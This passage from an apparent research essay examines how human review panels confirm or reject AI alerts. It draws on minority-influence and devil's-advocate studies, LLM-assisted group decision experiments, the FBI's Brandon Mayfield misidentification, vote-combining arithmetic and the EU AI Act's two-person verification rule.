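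Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has a cancer that screening finds, so a reader who doubts an alert is nearly always right. Experience may reinforce this doubt. A panel that recalls a healthy woman can learn of the mistake as soon as her tests come back, but a panel that dismisses an early cancer may not find out for three years, if ever. Readers will therefore see much more evidence that the software flags too many cases than that they dismiss too many. This is an inference, but showing panels the later outcomes of the alerts they rejected would test it. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers such feedback.

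**Consequences of acting.** A recall means more scans, sometimes a biopsy, and days or weeks of worry. Screening programmes set up these panels largely to spare healthy women that, so the panels are expected to reject weak flags. They lean toward not recalling, much as the jurors lean toward acquittal. The London officers seem to have leaned toward acting. A stop may have looked like a quick way to settle the matter, and the person was about to walk out of sight.

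## How a minority can change a panel's verdict

A panel that leans toward confirming alerts may still reject one if a member who doubts it persuades the others. That member starts at a disadvantage, because the larger side usually wins and colleagues tend to assume it is right. Social psychologists call the smaller side in a disagreement a minority, whoever its members are, and have studied how minorities sometimes win since the late 1960s.

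### Two people who called blue slides green

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that research on conformity explained how groups stay the same but not how they change. In 1969 he, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's experiment by putting the people who gave wrong answers in the minority. Each group had four real participants and two confederates, who judged the colour of slides that were all blue and varied only in brightness. Everyone had passed a colour vision test beforehand, so nobody could dismiss a strange answer as colour blindness.

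Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) report in *Minority Influence* that participants said "green" 8.42% of the time when the two confederates called every slide green. When the confederates said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the rate was 1.25%, not reliably different from the 0.25% among people who answered privately without any confederates. Moscovici concluded that a minority has to be consistent to have any influence.

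In 1976 he and Lage repeated the task to compare minorities with majorities. The table shows how often participants called a slide green. Without confederates, they did so 1.22% of the time.

| Confederates in a group of six | Always said green | Sometimes said blue |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.07% | 0.75% |
| Four | 40.16% | 12.07% |

Consistency helped both sides, but numbers helped more. Even a majority that contradicted itself had slightly more influence than a minority that never wavered.

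An effect of 8% or 10% would rarely change a verdict. But the confederates were plainly wrong and had only persistence to persuade with, so a reviewer who has spotted a real flaw in an alert should do better. However, the confederates worked in pairs, while a lone doubter on a panel of three has no ally, and having an ally almost eliminated errors in Asch's experiment.

### Private belief and public answers

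Moscovici also made the bolder claim that majorities change what people say while minorities change what they believe. He called the second effect conversion. After the 1969 sessions, participants took a separate test in which they named colours between blue and green. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of these colours green. According to *Studies in Social Influence* (Moscovici and Personnaz, 1980), the shift was larger among people who had never said "green" in front of the group. In 1976 the consistent majority changed four in ten public answers but had no detectable effect on the private test.

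Moscovici's explanation is that someone who disagrees with a majority thinks more about why the others see things differently than about the slide itself. Someone who hears a persistent minority dismisses it at first, then looks at the slide again to check whether the odd answer could be right. They still avoid siding with the minority in public, because that would make them deviant too, but by then their private view may have changed.

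Moscovici and Personnaz tried to show that perception itself had changed. People who stare at a blue slide and then at a white screen see a yellow-orange afterimage, while a green slide leaves a red-purple one. In their first experiment, 46 students sat with a confederate who called a blue slide green. The experimenter told some students that 82% of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and others that only 18% had. Afterimages shifted toward red-purple only when the confederate seemed to represent a minority. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established."

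Their caution was justified. Butera and colleagues describe one replication in which majorities produced the same shift as minorities, and another in which only participants who were suspicious of the experiment showed it. Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it harder might see more green. When Martin used a purer blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way. The most likely explanation is that a surprising answer makes people look more carefully, whether it comes from a majority or a minority. This effect is much less dramatic than conversion, but it might be more useful to a panel.

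A 1994 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues partly supported Moscovici's wider theory. Minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public answers. But majorities also changed private views, which the theory had ruled out. This fits the earlier evidence that people often follow others even when they answer anonymously.

A minority has limited effect on a panel's verdict if the colleagues it sways keep their doubts to themselves, because the verdict depends on what members say at the time. If a colleague is half persuaded that a face match is false but votes with the majority anyway, the alert stands. The doubt may help in a later, similar case. A second, secret vote after the discussion might reveal some of it in time to affect the current one.

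A minority also loses influence when others have an easy explanation for its disagreement. In 1984 Mugny ran a version of Asch's line experiment in which he told some participants that the task involved optical illusions. The majority changed those participants' public and private answers, but the minority changed neither. People apparently assumed that an illusion had fooled the minority. Reviewers who believe that software can detect things invisible to the human eye have a similar explanation when a colleague can't see what the software flagged.

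A minority's chances also depend on which verdict it favours. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux studied six-person mock juries that began split four to two over a civil lawsuit. Verdicts tended to move toward "not liable". As with the pull toward acquittal in criminal juries, a minority probably has a better chance when the panel's default is on its side. A lone reviewer who wants to reject an alert would therefore have a better chance on a panel that must be sure before it acts.

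### Dissent that helps even when it is wrong

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed that the main benefit of dissent is that hearing a minority makes people think about a problem more broadly, so they may find a better answer than either side had offered. She argued that people assume a majority is right and worry about its disapproval, so they concentrate on its answer and neglect the alternatives. Unlike Moscovici's claim, hers doesn't require the dissenter to persuade anyone or to be right.

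She and Wachtler tested it in 1983 with a puzzle. Participants saw a simple shape and six complicated figures, three of which had the shape hidden inside them. One of the three was easy to spot. In groups of six, either two or four confederates picked the easy figure and one difficult figure, which was only sometimes correct.

Participants copied the confederates more often when there were four of them than when there were two. When there were only two, participants found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the confederates were right. Participants did not make more new mistakes, so they weren't merely guessing more.

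Suppose a reviewer objects to a face match because the ears look different. A colleague compares the ears and finds that they match, but notices that the footage is dated during the man's stay in hospital. The objection was mistaken, but it led the panel to the right verdict.

The puzzle makes dissent look a little more useful than it is, because it had several right answers and extra searching could only help. An alert, by contrast, is either true or false. If most alerts are true, most objections will lead to extra work on a case that the panel would have decided correctly anyway, and some will lead the panel to abandon a correct decision. Nemeth's effect is most useful when a file contains a lot of evidence that nobody has examined.

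### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Organisations can't count on someone disagreeing when they need it, so they sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. An authentic dissenter believes the view they argue for.

In an early comparison of devil's advocates and real dissenters, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view. They didn't know what the advocate really believed, which might have weakened the effect. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three kinds of advocate. The group knew that the first agreed with the assigned position, knew that the second disagreed with it, and didn't know the third's opinion. A real dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people produced.

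An advocate who sincerely held the assigned view was still less effective than a real dissenter. This suggests that the assignment itself weakens an argument. Listeners know that the advocate would have objected whatever the evidence, so they learn nothing about the case from the objection. They may also give the advocate less credit for courage, because a real dissenter shows some conviction by risking colleagues' annoyance.

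Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey's *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both kinds of dissent on 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies. They worked in groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed at the outset, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to reduce the common habit of looking mainly for information that supports the option a group already likes. This fits a later finding by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that groups made better decisions when their members began with different first choices.

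An appointed devil's advocate is still probably better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Schwenk in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Genuine and assigned dissent may also work well together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups were less prone to keep investing in a losing option when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave people who already had doubts permission to voice them.

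That is little help when an alert has convinced all three reviewers. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a more demanding exercise for such cases, in which someone spends several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. A police force could reasonably do a shorter version before an arrest that rests on a face match, but a panel with 200 flagged posts to review by the evening would not have time.

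### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model could argue against every alert without the fatigue or strained relationships that a person in that role might face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, who ran the 2023 reoffending experiment, tried this approach in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. For each of eight defendants, members first predicted privately whether the person would reoffend. They then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and predicted again. The majority prediction became the group's decision.

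The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a blind spot by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences. In the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the rest had one of four versions, all built on GPT-3.5. Two versions opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the answer that most members had first given. In each pair, one version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward. The other read each message throughout the discussion and replied only when a member had given a reason for the position it was meant to oppose.

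Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp made groups more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points on a case that half the groups get right. Over eight such cases, that is roughly half an extra correct answer.

The evidence for this gain is thin. The *p*-value was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the plausible range runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The researchers also compared four advocates with the same baseline. If none of them had an effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five.

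None of the four advocates significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, though reducing this is the job a review panel would want an advocate for. The interactive advocates did somewhat better than the silent ones, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063). Most of the gain in accuracy came from the kind of defendants RiskComp was trained on. Accuracy did not reliably improve for the group that the researchers had left out of the training, where RiskComp was wrong most often. The advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained it, so it could not warn anyone that RiskComp was less reliable for this group.

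Groups whose advocate criticised RiskComp and then fell silent followed its correct predictions slightly more often than groups without an advocate, the reverse of what the designers might have expected. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.062), but it resembles Nemeth's finding that people respond to a devil's advocate by thinking of more reasons for the view under attack.

The advocates that opposed the majority had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because they argued against RiskComp when most members agreed with it and for RiskComp when most members had overruled it. An organisation worried about drift would want such an advocate only when most members agreed with RiskComp.

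Groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp had longer discussions, writing about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. They were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 where the advocate criticised RiskComp only at the start. They also gave the lowest ratings to the information they got from teammates, scoring its usefulness at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. A manager who relied on staff surveys would probably have switched off this advocate, although it was the only one that worked. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as it helped them.

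The chat logs show that some members welcomed its questions, but it repeated itself and kept asking about facts that were not in the profile. One group decided to ignore it, and a member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

These results may not carry over to a more accurate machine. An advocate that always opposed RiskComp was right in about 44% of cases. If 90% of alerts are true, an advocate that opposes every alert will be right in only 10% of cases. It would have to be much better at detecting when its case is weak, or reviewers would learn to ignore it.

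### Speaking up for a junior reviewer

A language model might also help a real dissenter who is afraid to speak. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide together whether the junior deserved a bonus. The groups chose whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Different instructions steered the seniors toward the safe option and the junior toward a riskier one.

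Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In the decision with AI, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers hoped it would protect juniors better than ordinary anonymity, because the seniors wouldn't know that the group contained a dissenter.

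The table gives the juniors' average ratings out of 7.

| | No AI | AI argues back | AI argues back and relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier with the process and felt less marginalised when the AI argued back, but they felt no safer to disagree. The private channel worsened all three measures. Juniors who used it wrote somewhat longer messages, then watched the seniors dismiss the views they had passed on through the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

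The research on devil's advocates offers one explanation. The channel presented an objection that its author was willing to press as the work of a machine that objected every eight messages. This removed whatever force the objection had as authentic dissent and kept any other member who had doubts from discovering an ally. The experiment did not test a channel that labeled the objection "one member of this panel disagrees", which would protect the junior less but might persuade the panel more.

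None of this shows whether AI support leads to better decisions, because the tasks had no correct answer. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred, and one junior thought it would be better to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same. An organisation could easily mistake the rise in satisfaction for better verdicts, but Chiang and colleagues found that the most accurate groups had the lowest opinion of their own performance.

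Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups but did not significantly change how safe people felt. This paper and the 2026 paper seem to describe the same 12 groups, because the juniors' ratings and some of the interview quotations match, so the earlier paper does not appear to add independent support. Only 12 juniors experienced each form of AI support. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the private channel but do not test it, and they warn that amplifying minority opinions that nobody has checked may introduce new biases.

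### The reviewer who always objects

An objection is evidence that an alert is false only if the reviewer is more likely to object to false alerts than to true ones. A member who objects to everything therefore gives the panel no such evidence, even if mistaken dissent improves thinking. Three reviewers can be compared using the earlier example of 100 alerts, 90 true and 10 false.

| Reviewer | Objects to false alerts (of 10) | Objects to true alerts (of 90) | Share of objections that are right | Share of unopposed alerts that are false |
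|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 6 | 9 | 40% | 5% |
| Frequent | 9 | 45 | 17% | 2% |
| Constant | 10 | 90 | 10% | none unopposed |

The constant objector opposes every false alert, but colleagues learn nothing from the objections, because an alert has the same 10% chance of being false before and after one. The frequent objector is more useful than the low success rate suggests, because it is a good sign that an alert is true when this reviewer doesn't object.

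A constant objector still affects the verdicts. Suppose the other two reviewers each confirm 90% of true alerts and 60% of false ones, and all three vote independently. The panel then confirms an alert only if both of the other reviewers vote to confirm it. It rejects 6.4 of the 10 false alerts, compared with 3.5 for a panel of three ordinary reviewers, but it also rejects 17 true alerts instead of two or three. Overall, it gets 79 decisions right, compared with 91 for the ordinary panel and 85 for one ordinary reviewer working alone.

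A reviewer who applies a steady standard to alerts will object to some and confirm others, because alerts differ. This is compatible with Moscovici's experiment, in which the minority succeeded by giving the same answer every time. His slides were all the same colour, so someone with a steady view would describe them all the same way.

A variation on the blue-green task supports this reading. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki let people name more than one colour for each slide. Some confederates always said "green", while others said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates whose answers followed a pattern had more influence than those who always said "green", and participants thought them more confident and more perceptive. Butera and colleagues also describe experiments in which minorities that took an extreme position on everything won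 less open agreement than equally consistent but more flexible ones. A few studies found that minorities that seemed dogmatic pushed people further from their view.

Repetition also wears people out. One senior in Lee and colleagues' 2025 paper said the AI's counterarguments had been useful as a trigger at first, but "the further it went on," the more they ignored it. That experiment lasted less than two hours. A reviewer who has objected to every alert for a year has probably lost most of their power to make anyone look again, even when the objection is right.

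### Recording reasons

Even a good reviewer's unexplained objection is often not enough to reject an alert, though it is a good reason to look again. The selective reviewer in the table is six times as likely to object to a false alert as to a true one, yet 60% of the alerts this reviewer opposes are true.

A reviewer who writes down the reason for an objection gives colleagues something to check. They can check a reason like "the man was in hospital that day" no matter who wrote it, so even a reviewer who constantly objects can change the verdict with it. "The image is unclear" could apply to many alerts, and a reviewer who keeps writing it is giving little more than a blanket objection.

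A written reason can still go unread. Because the seniors in their experiment so often ignored the AI, Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a group to respond to a counterargument before it votes, for example with a short reply from each member. They haven't tested this. It would probably work best if the reply had to address the specific point, since a member could write "noted" without thinking about the counterargument.

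An organisation that keeps records can also tell selective objectors from constant ones, if it eventually learns which alerts were false. This may not take long. If six of the selective reviewer's first 15 objections were right, luck is unlikely to be the reason, because someone who objected at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. Colleagues would then have good reason to take the reviewer's next objection seriously, even if the reviewer is junior. Without such records, they are likely to judge a dissenter by rank or manner.

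### A right to escalate

In Lee and colleagues' study, juniors could speak, but they could not change a decision unless the seniors agreed. A right to escalate would let a member who thought an alert worth another look send it for a second review, even if the rest of the panel had voted to confirm it. None of the experiments above gave dissenters this right, so its value has to be estimated.

Suppose all three members are as good as the selective reviewer and make their mistakes independently. By majority vote, they would reject 6.5 of the 10 false alerts and 2.5 of the 90 true ones. If any one of them could send an alert to a second review, they would send 9.4 of the false alerts and 24.4 of the true ones. A second review that was right 90% of the time would then reject 8.4 false alerts and 2.4 true ones. The organisation would catch about two more of the machine's mistakes than by majority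 vote without losing more true alerts, but it would have to review 34 cases twice. The gain would be smaller if the reviewers tended to miss the same false alerts.

A panel member who objected to every alert would send all 100 to a second review. One solution is to limit each member to, say, 15 escalations per 100 alerts. The objector would then have to choose which alerts to escalate, and those choices would show which ones they doubted most. If the software got worse, the limit would have to rise so that reviewers didn't run out of escalations when the machine was making the most mistakes.

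## Judging independently before the panel meets

A reviewer who has seen an alert and heard a colleague confirm it may never form an opinion that differs from the machine's, and without one cannot object. Organisations often try to prevent this by asking reviewers to judge independently, which can mean recording a judgment either before learning what colleagues think or before learning the machine's answer.

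| | Knows colleagues' views | Knows the machine's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from both | No | No | The two radiologists who first read each mammogram in Stockholm |
| Separate from colleagues only | No | Yes | Reviewers who all see an alert, then vote without talking |
| Separate from the machine only | Yes | No | Puzzle teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the advice |
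| Separate from neither | Yes | Yes | Groups that discussed COMPAS's predictions |

Panel members who see only alerts will find it hard to judge cases independently of the software. Even if the alert box is hidden, they know that the software flagged every case in the queue. To conceal its verdicts, the organisation would have to mix in cases that the software did not flag.

Separation stops reviewers from copying an answer, but they can still make the same mistakes because they read the same file.

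### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which identified it on 19 March as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI apologised.

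The review's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reconstructs the mistake. An FBI examiner marked seven features on the Madrid print and ran a computer search of the FBI's files, which returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield ranked fourth. By a rare coincidence, as many as ten features of the Madrid print roughly matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's.

After the examiner noticed the resemblance, he began to interpret the blurred Madrid print in light of Mayfield's clear one. He changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had originally marked to fit Mayfield's print better. Four of the five had been right the first time. He also found five more points of similarity that matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Part of the Madrid print plainly didn't fit Mayfield's, and the FBI examiners explained it away as a second touch.

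A second examiner then verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already declared it. The head of the unit reviewed their results and agreed, and later admitted that his high regard for both examiners had biased him. A court-appointed expert, assigned to check the FBI's work, also named Mayfield.

It is not clear that each person simply followed the one before. A panel of outside fingerprint experts thought that knowing the first verdict had "tainted" the later ones, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. The second examiner had declined to be interviewed and left no notes. The court's expert made the same mistake despite having no reason to protect the FBI.

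The argument about the court's expert is weaker than it seems because, although he was independent of the FBI as an institution, he knew its answer when he examined the prints. In a later presentation, he recalled that after counting eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". An examiner who knew nothing of the earlier verdicts would have had a better chance of catching the error, but could still have missed it when faced with the same ten similarities.

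The investigators also rejected the idea that the examiners had trusted the computer too much, since it had offered 20 candidates and most searches produce no match. They thought the search itself was the danger. A search through tens of millions of people's prints finds the ones most likely to confuse an examiner, whether or not the right person is among them. One expert who had spent 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which had started with a computer search. Nobody counted the correct identifications that started the same way, so these figures don't give an error rate. Face-recognition software poses a similar problem, since the people it wrongly picks out will tend to look like the person on camera.

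### Blind verification and examining the evidence first

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. If the laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can infer the first's conclusion from the request, even when the verdict is withheld. Panel members can likewise infer the AI's verdict if their queue contains only alerts.

An FBI review team proposed that each laboratory report include one blind check with a decoy pair of prints alongside the real pair, according to the *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, another chapter of the 2006 review. Up to 10% of these checks would contain only non-matches, and difficult ones. The Inspector General's office supported the idea but noted that verifiers would be able to tell which check was blind and might take less care over the rest. It recommended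 including non-matches in a small share of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also worried about what would happen when a verifier disagreed. The head of the unit could not recall settling such a dispute since taking over in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Either the first examiners were extremely careful or the verifiers rarely challenged them. The review team wanted a formal process for resolving conflicts, but the office feared that colleagues would talk the verifier into agreeing. It suggested giving the case to new examiners, who would start again. A panel that holds an extra meeting whenever its members disagree could bring back the pressure that separate judgments were meant to avoid.

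Another reform addressed the way Mayfield's print had changed the examiner's reading of the evidence. Examiners would write down what they saw in the crime-scene print before studying a candidate. They could change their minds later, but the record would show it. Doing this in full for every computer search would waste time, so the office suggested that examiners glance at the candidates first and, if one looked close, put it aside and finish their notes before comparing it in detail. Even a glance, though, lets the candidate influence the examiner a little. By 2011, when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, the FBI had adopted the stricter rule that examiners must document their analysis before seeing any known print.

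The 2011 review assessed whether the FBI had adopted the recommendations, not whether errors had fallen, so it shows that a large laboratory can work this way but not how much it helps. The FBI did have different examiners blindly recheck 16 earlier identifications from computer searches, and they confirmed all 16. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%.

The extra documentation alone was costly. The office warned that the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases.

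### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

Fingerprint examiners must eventually look at the candidate, but in many other tasks a person never needs to see the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues studied a way of combining human and machine judgments that takes advantage of this:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
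4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and breaks the tie.

The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, and doctors had classified growths in colonoscopy videos. Other participants had looked for fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines, rated whether beer and book reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of unaided people, then compared the results with those of individuals who had received the AI's advice.

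The combined judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about 4.5 points. The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice in these cases adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The second person did worse than the advised people when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who received advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

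About 21 of every 100 cases were of the first type and 13 of the second, so the tiebreaker gained nearly eight correct decisions and lost about four.

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard way of separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Here the first quantity is how well people distinguish right advice from wrong:

*d′* = *z*(share of correct advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

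The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The overall figures of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.4, where zero would mean that people couldn't tell good advice from bad. They could distinguish the two slightly, but they were reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice.

The method did worse on the cases that matter most to a panel meant to catch the machine's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the combined judgments were right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, and 17 points less often than people with no AI. The method raised accuracy overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

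It also fails when people are bad at the task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, combining two such people with the AI would give an accuracy of about 69%. In this dataset, the method did worse than three of the seven versions of AI advice that came with explanations. Across all the datasets with explanations, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons.

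With a weak tiebreaker, people did worse than they would have with AI advice. Since the tiebreaker sees only the disputed cases, an organisation can save its best reviewers for that role.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The method sometimes used two people while the alternative always used one, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. The people in the datasets also didn't know that a colleague might settle the case, so they didn't have that reason to put in less effort. In a real workplace, the first reviewer might well check less carefully, as people sharing a monitoring task did in the Berlin experiments.

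### Two reviewers and a machine, or three reviewers?

A design can be the most accurate overall and still be poor at catching the machine's errors. Suppose, for example, that each reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the machine is wrong 20% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

By the majority-vote formula given earlier, three reviewers who vote without the machine go wrong 21.6% of the time.

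Now replace one reviewer with the machine. When the machine is right, the majority errs only if both reviewers do, which happens 9% of the time. When the machine is wrong, the majority errs unless both reviewers are right, which means it errs 51% of the time. Overall:

0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 51% = 17.4%

The table adds some alternatives. The row for an advised reviewer assumes that people follow contrary advice as often as they did in Berger and colleagues' data.

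| Who decides | Wrong when the machine is right | Wrong when the machine is wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| One reviewer, no machine | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One reviewer with the machine's advice | 20% | 44% | 25% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Majority of two reviewers and the machine | 9% | 51% | 17.4% |
| Machine, unless three reviewers all disagree | 2.7% | 65.7% | 15.3% |

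The machine should have a vote if the goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible. However, three reviewers who never see its answer are much better at catching its mistakes, although they make more mistakes in total than the machine would alone.

For most organisations, the choice between a human and a machine as the third reviewer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of 100 alerts, 80 of them true, giving the machine the third vote would prevent about ten true alerts from being rejected but let through about six more false ones. Three human reviewers are the better choice if confirming a false alert is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one, as it may well be for face matches.

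Replacing one of three reviewers with a machine would reduce the human work. Two reviewers and a machine would need about 138 human judgments per 100 cases, because the second reviewer would be needed in only 38 of them. Three reviewers would need about 242, even if the third judged only the cases on which the first two disagreed.

Two reviewers like these improve on the machine only if it is right less than about 84% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, adding them would raise the error rate from 10% to about 13%.

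The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that errors are independent. It assumes a second reviewer catches 70% of the machine's errors, but the tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' data caught only 47% of the machine errors that the first person had caught. At that rate, two reviewers and a machine would be wrong in about 67% of the cases where the machine was wrong, instead of 51%.

### The European Union's two-person rule

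European law will soon require separate human checks of remote biometric identifications, such as when software matches a face on camera with a database. Under *Article 14*(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to AI alerts in general, so it won't affect panels that review scans or posts.

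The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These areas include the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

Police would still face other limits when they use an AI system to search recorded footage. The consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans police decisions that harm someone's legal position and rest solely on the system's output. Police must also obtain authorisation to use the system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender, but not to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts. One officer's brief check might be enough for police to argue that a decision didn't rest solely on the software.

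The two-person rule is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category of system. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The word "separately" could make a large difference. Two reviewers who each wrongly confirm 30% of false matches will both do so only 9% of the time if they judge independently, but 30% of the time if the second always copies the first. (Independence also has a price. If each reviewer confirms 70% of true matches, the pair will confirm only 49% of them.)

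Yet the EU AI Act doesn't define the word. Under Recital 73, part of the explanatory text before the rules, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The recital also suggests that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm" at different times, but not whether the second knew the first's answer or whether either of them compared the faces.

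Article 14 does not prohibit the second person from seeing the first's verdict, and it does not require either person to examine the camera image before seeing the machine's candidate. If one reviewer refuses to confirm a match, the wording doesn't clearly stop the organisation from asking more people until two have confirmed it. The European Commission could settle these questions in the guidelines that the amended Act provides for.

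### A procedure for a panel

The evidence suggests a procedure that keeps each member's judgment separate for as long as possible, then lets the panel use both the machine's answer and the members' reasons:

1. Someone outside the panel mixes the alerts with cases that the software passed, and with a few test cases whose right answers are known.
2. Each member studies the case alone, without seeing the machine's answer or a colleague's, and records a verdict with a reason that others can check.
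3. The machine's answer then appears to all the members at once.
4. Each member records a second verdict before seeing anyone else's, and explains any change.
5. The members share their reasons, then their verdicts, and discuss the case.
6. They vote, and the record keeps any dissenting verdict with its reason.
7. The organisation scores the test cases and gives each member their own results.

The machine's answer in a face match includes the candidate's photograph, so the members would first describe the face on camera, noting features such as the ears and any scars. They would then compare it with a photograph without knowing whether the software had called the pair a match.

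The two sets of private verdicts show where a panel goes wrong. Suppose it judges 100 false test alerts. A majority of the first verdicts would reject 70 of them, a majority of the second would reject 55, and the panel finally rejects 48. The panel lost 15 correct rejections because members saw the machine's answer, and another seven because of the discussion. Fixing the first problem requires changing how or when members see the alert, while fixing the second requires changing the meeting.

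Parts of this procedure have much better support than others. In the table, direct evidence means experiments in which people worked with a machine.

| Step | Direct evidence | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the machine's answer | Mixed | The FBI's rule on examining the evidence first |
| Write down reasons | None | The FBI's documentation reforms |
| Revise at the same time | None | Research on information cascades |
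| Share reasons before verdicts | None | Experiments on human groups |
| Record dissent | None | Research on minority influence |
| Include test cases | None | The FBI's plan for decoys |
| Give members individual results | Yes, for how thoroughly people check | Research on social loafing |

Judging first helped physicians make accurate diagnoses, but barely reduced how often radiologists gave up a correct reading for the AI's wrong one. The comparison of puzzle teams that saw the advice early with teams that saw it late was too small to be conclusive. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, and the steps could interact. For instance, writing down a reason might make people less willing to abandon a wrong first answer.

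### The costs of separate judgments

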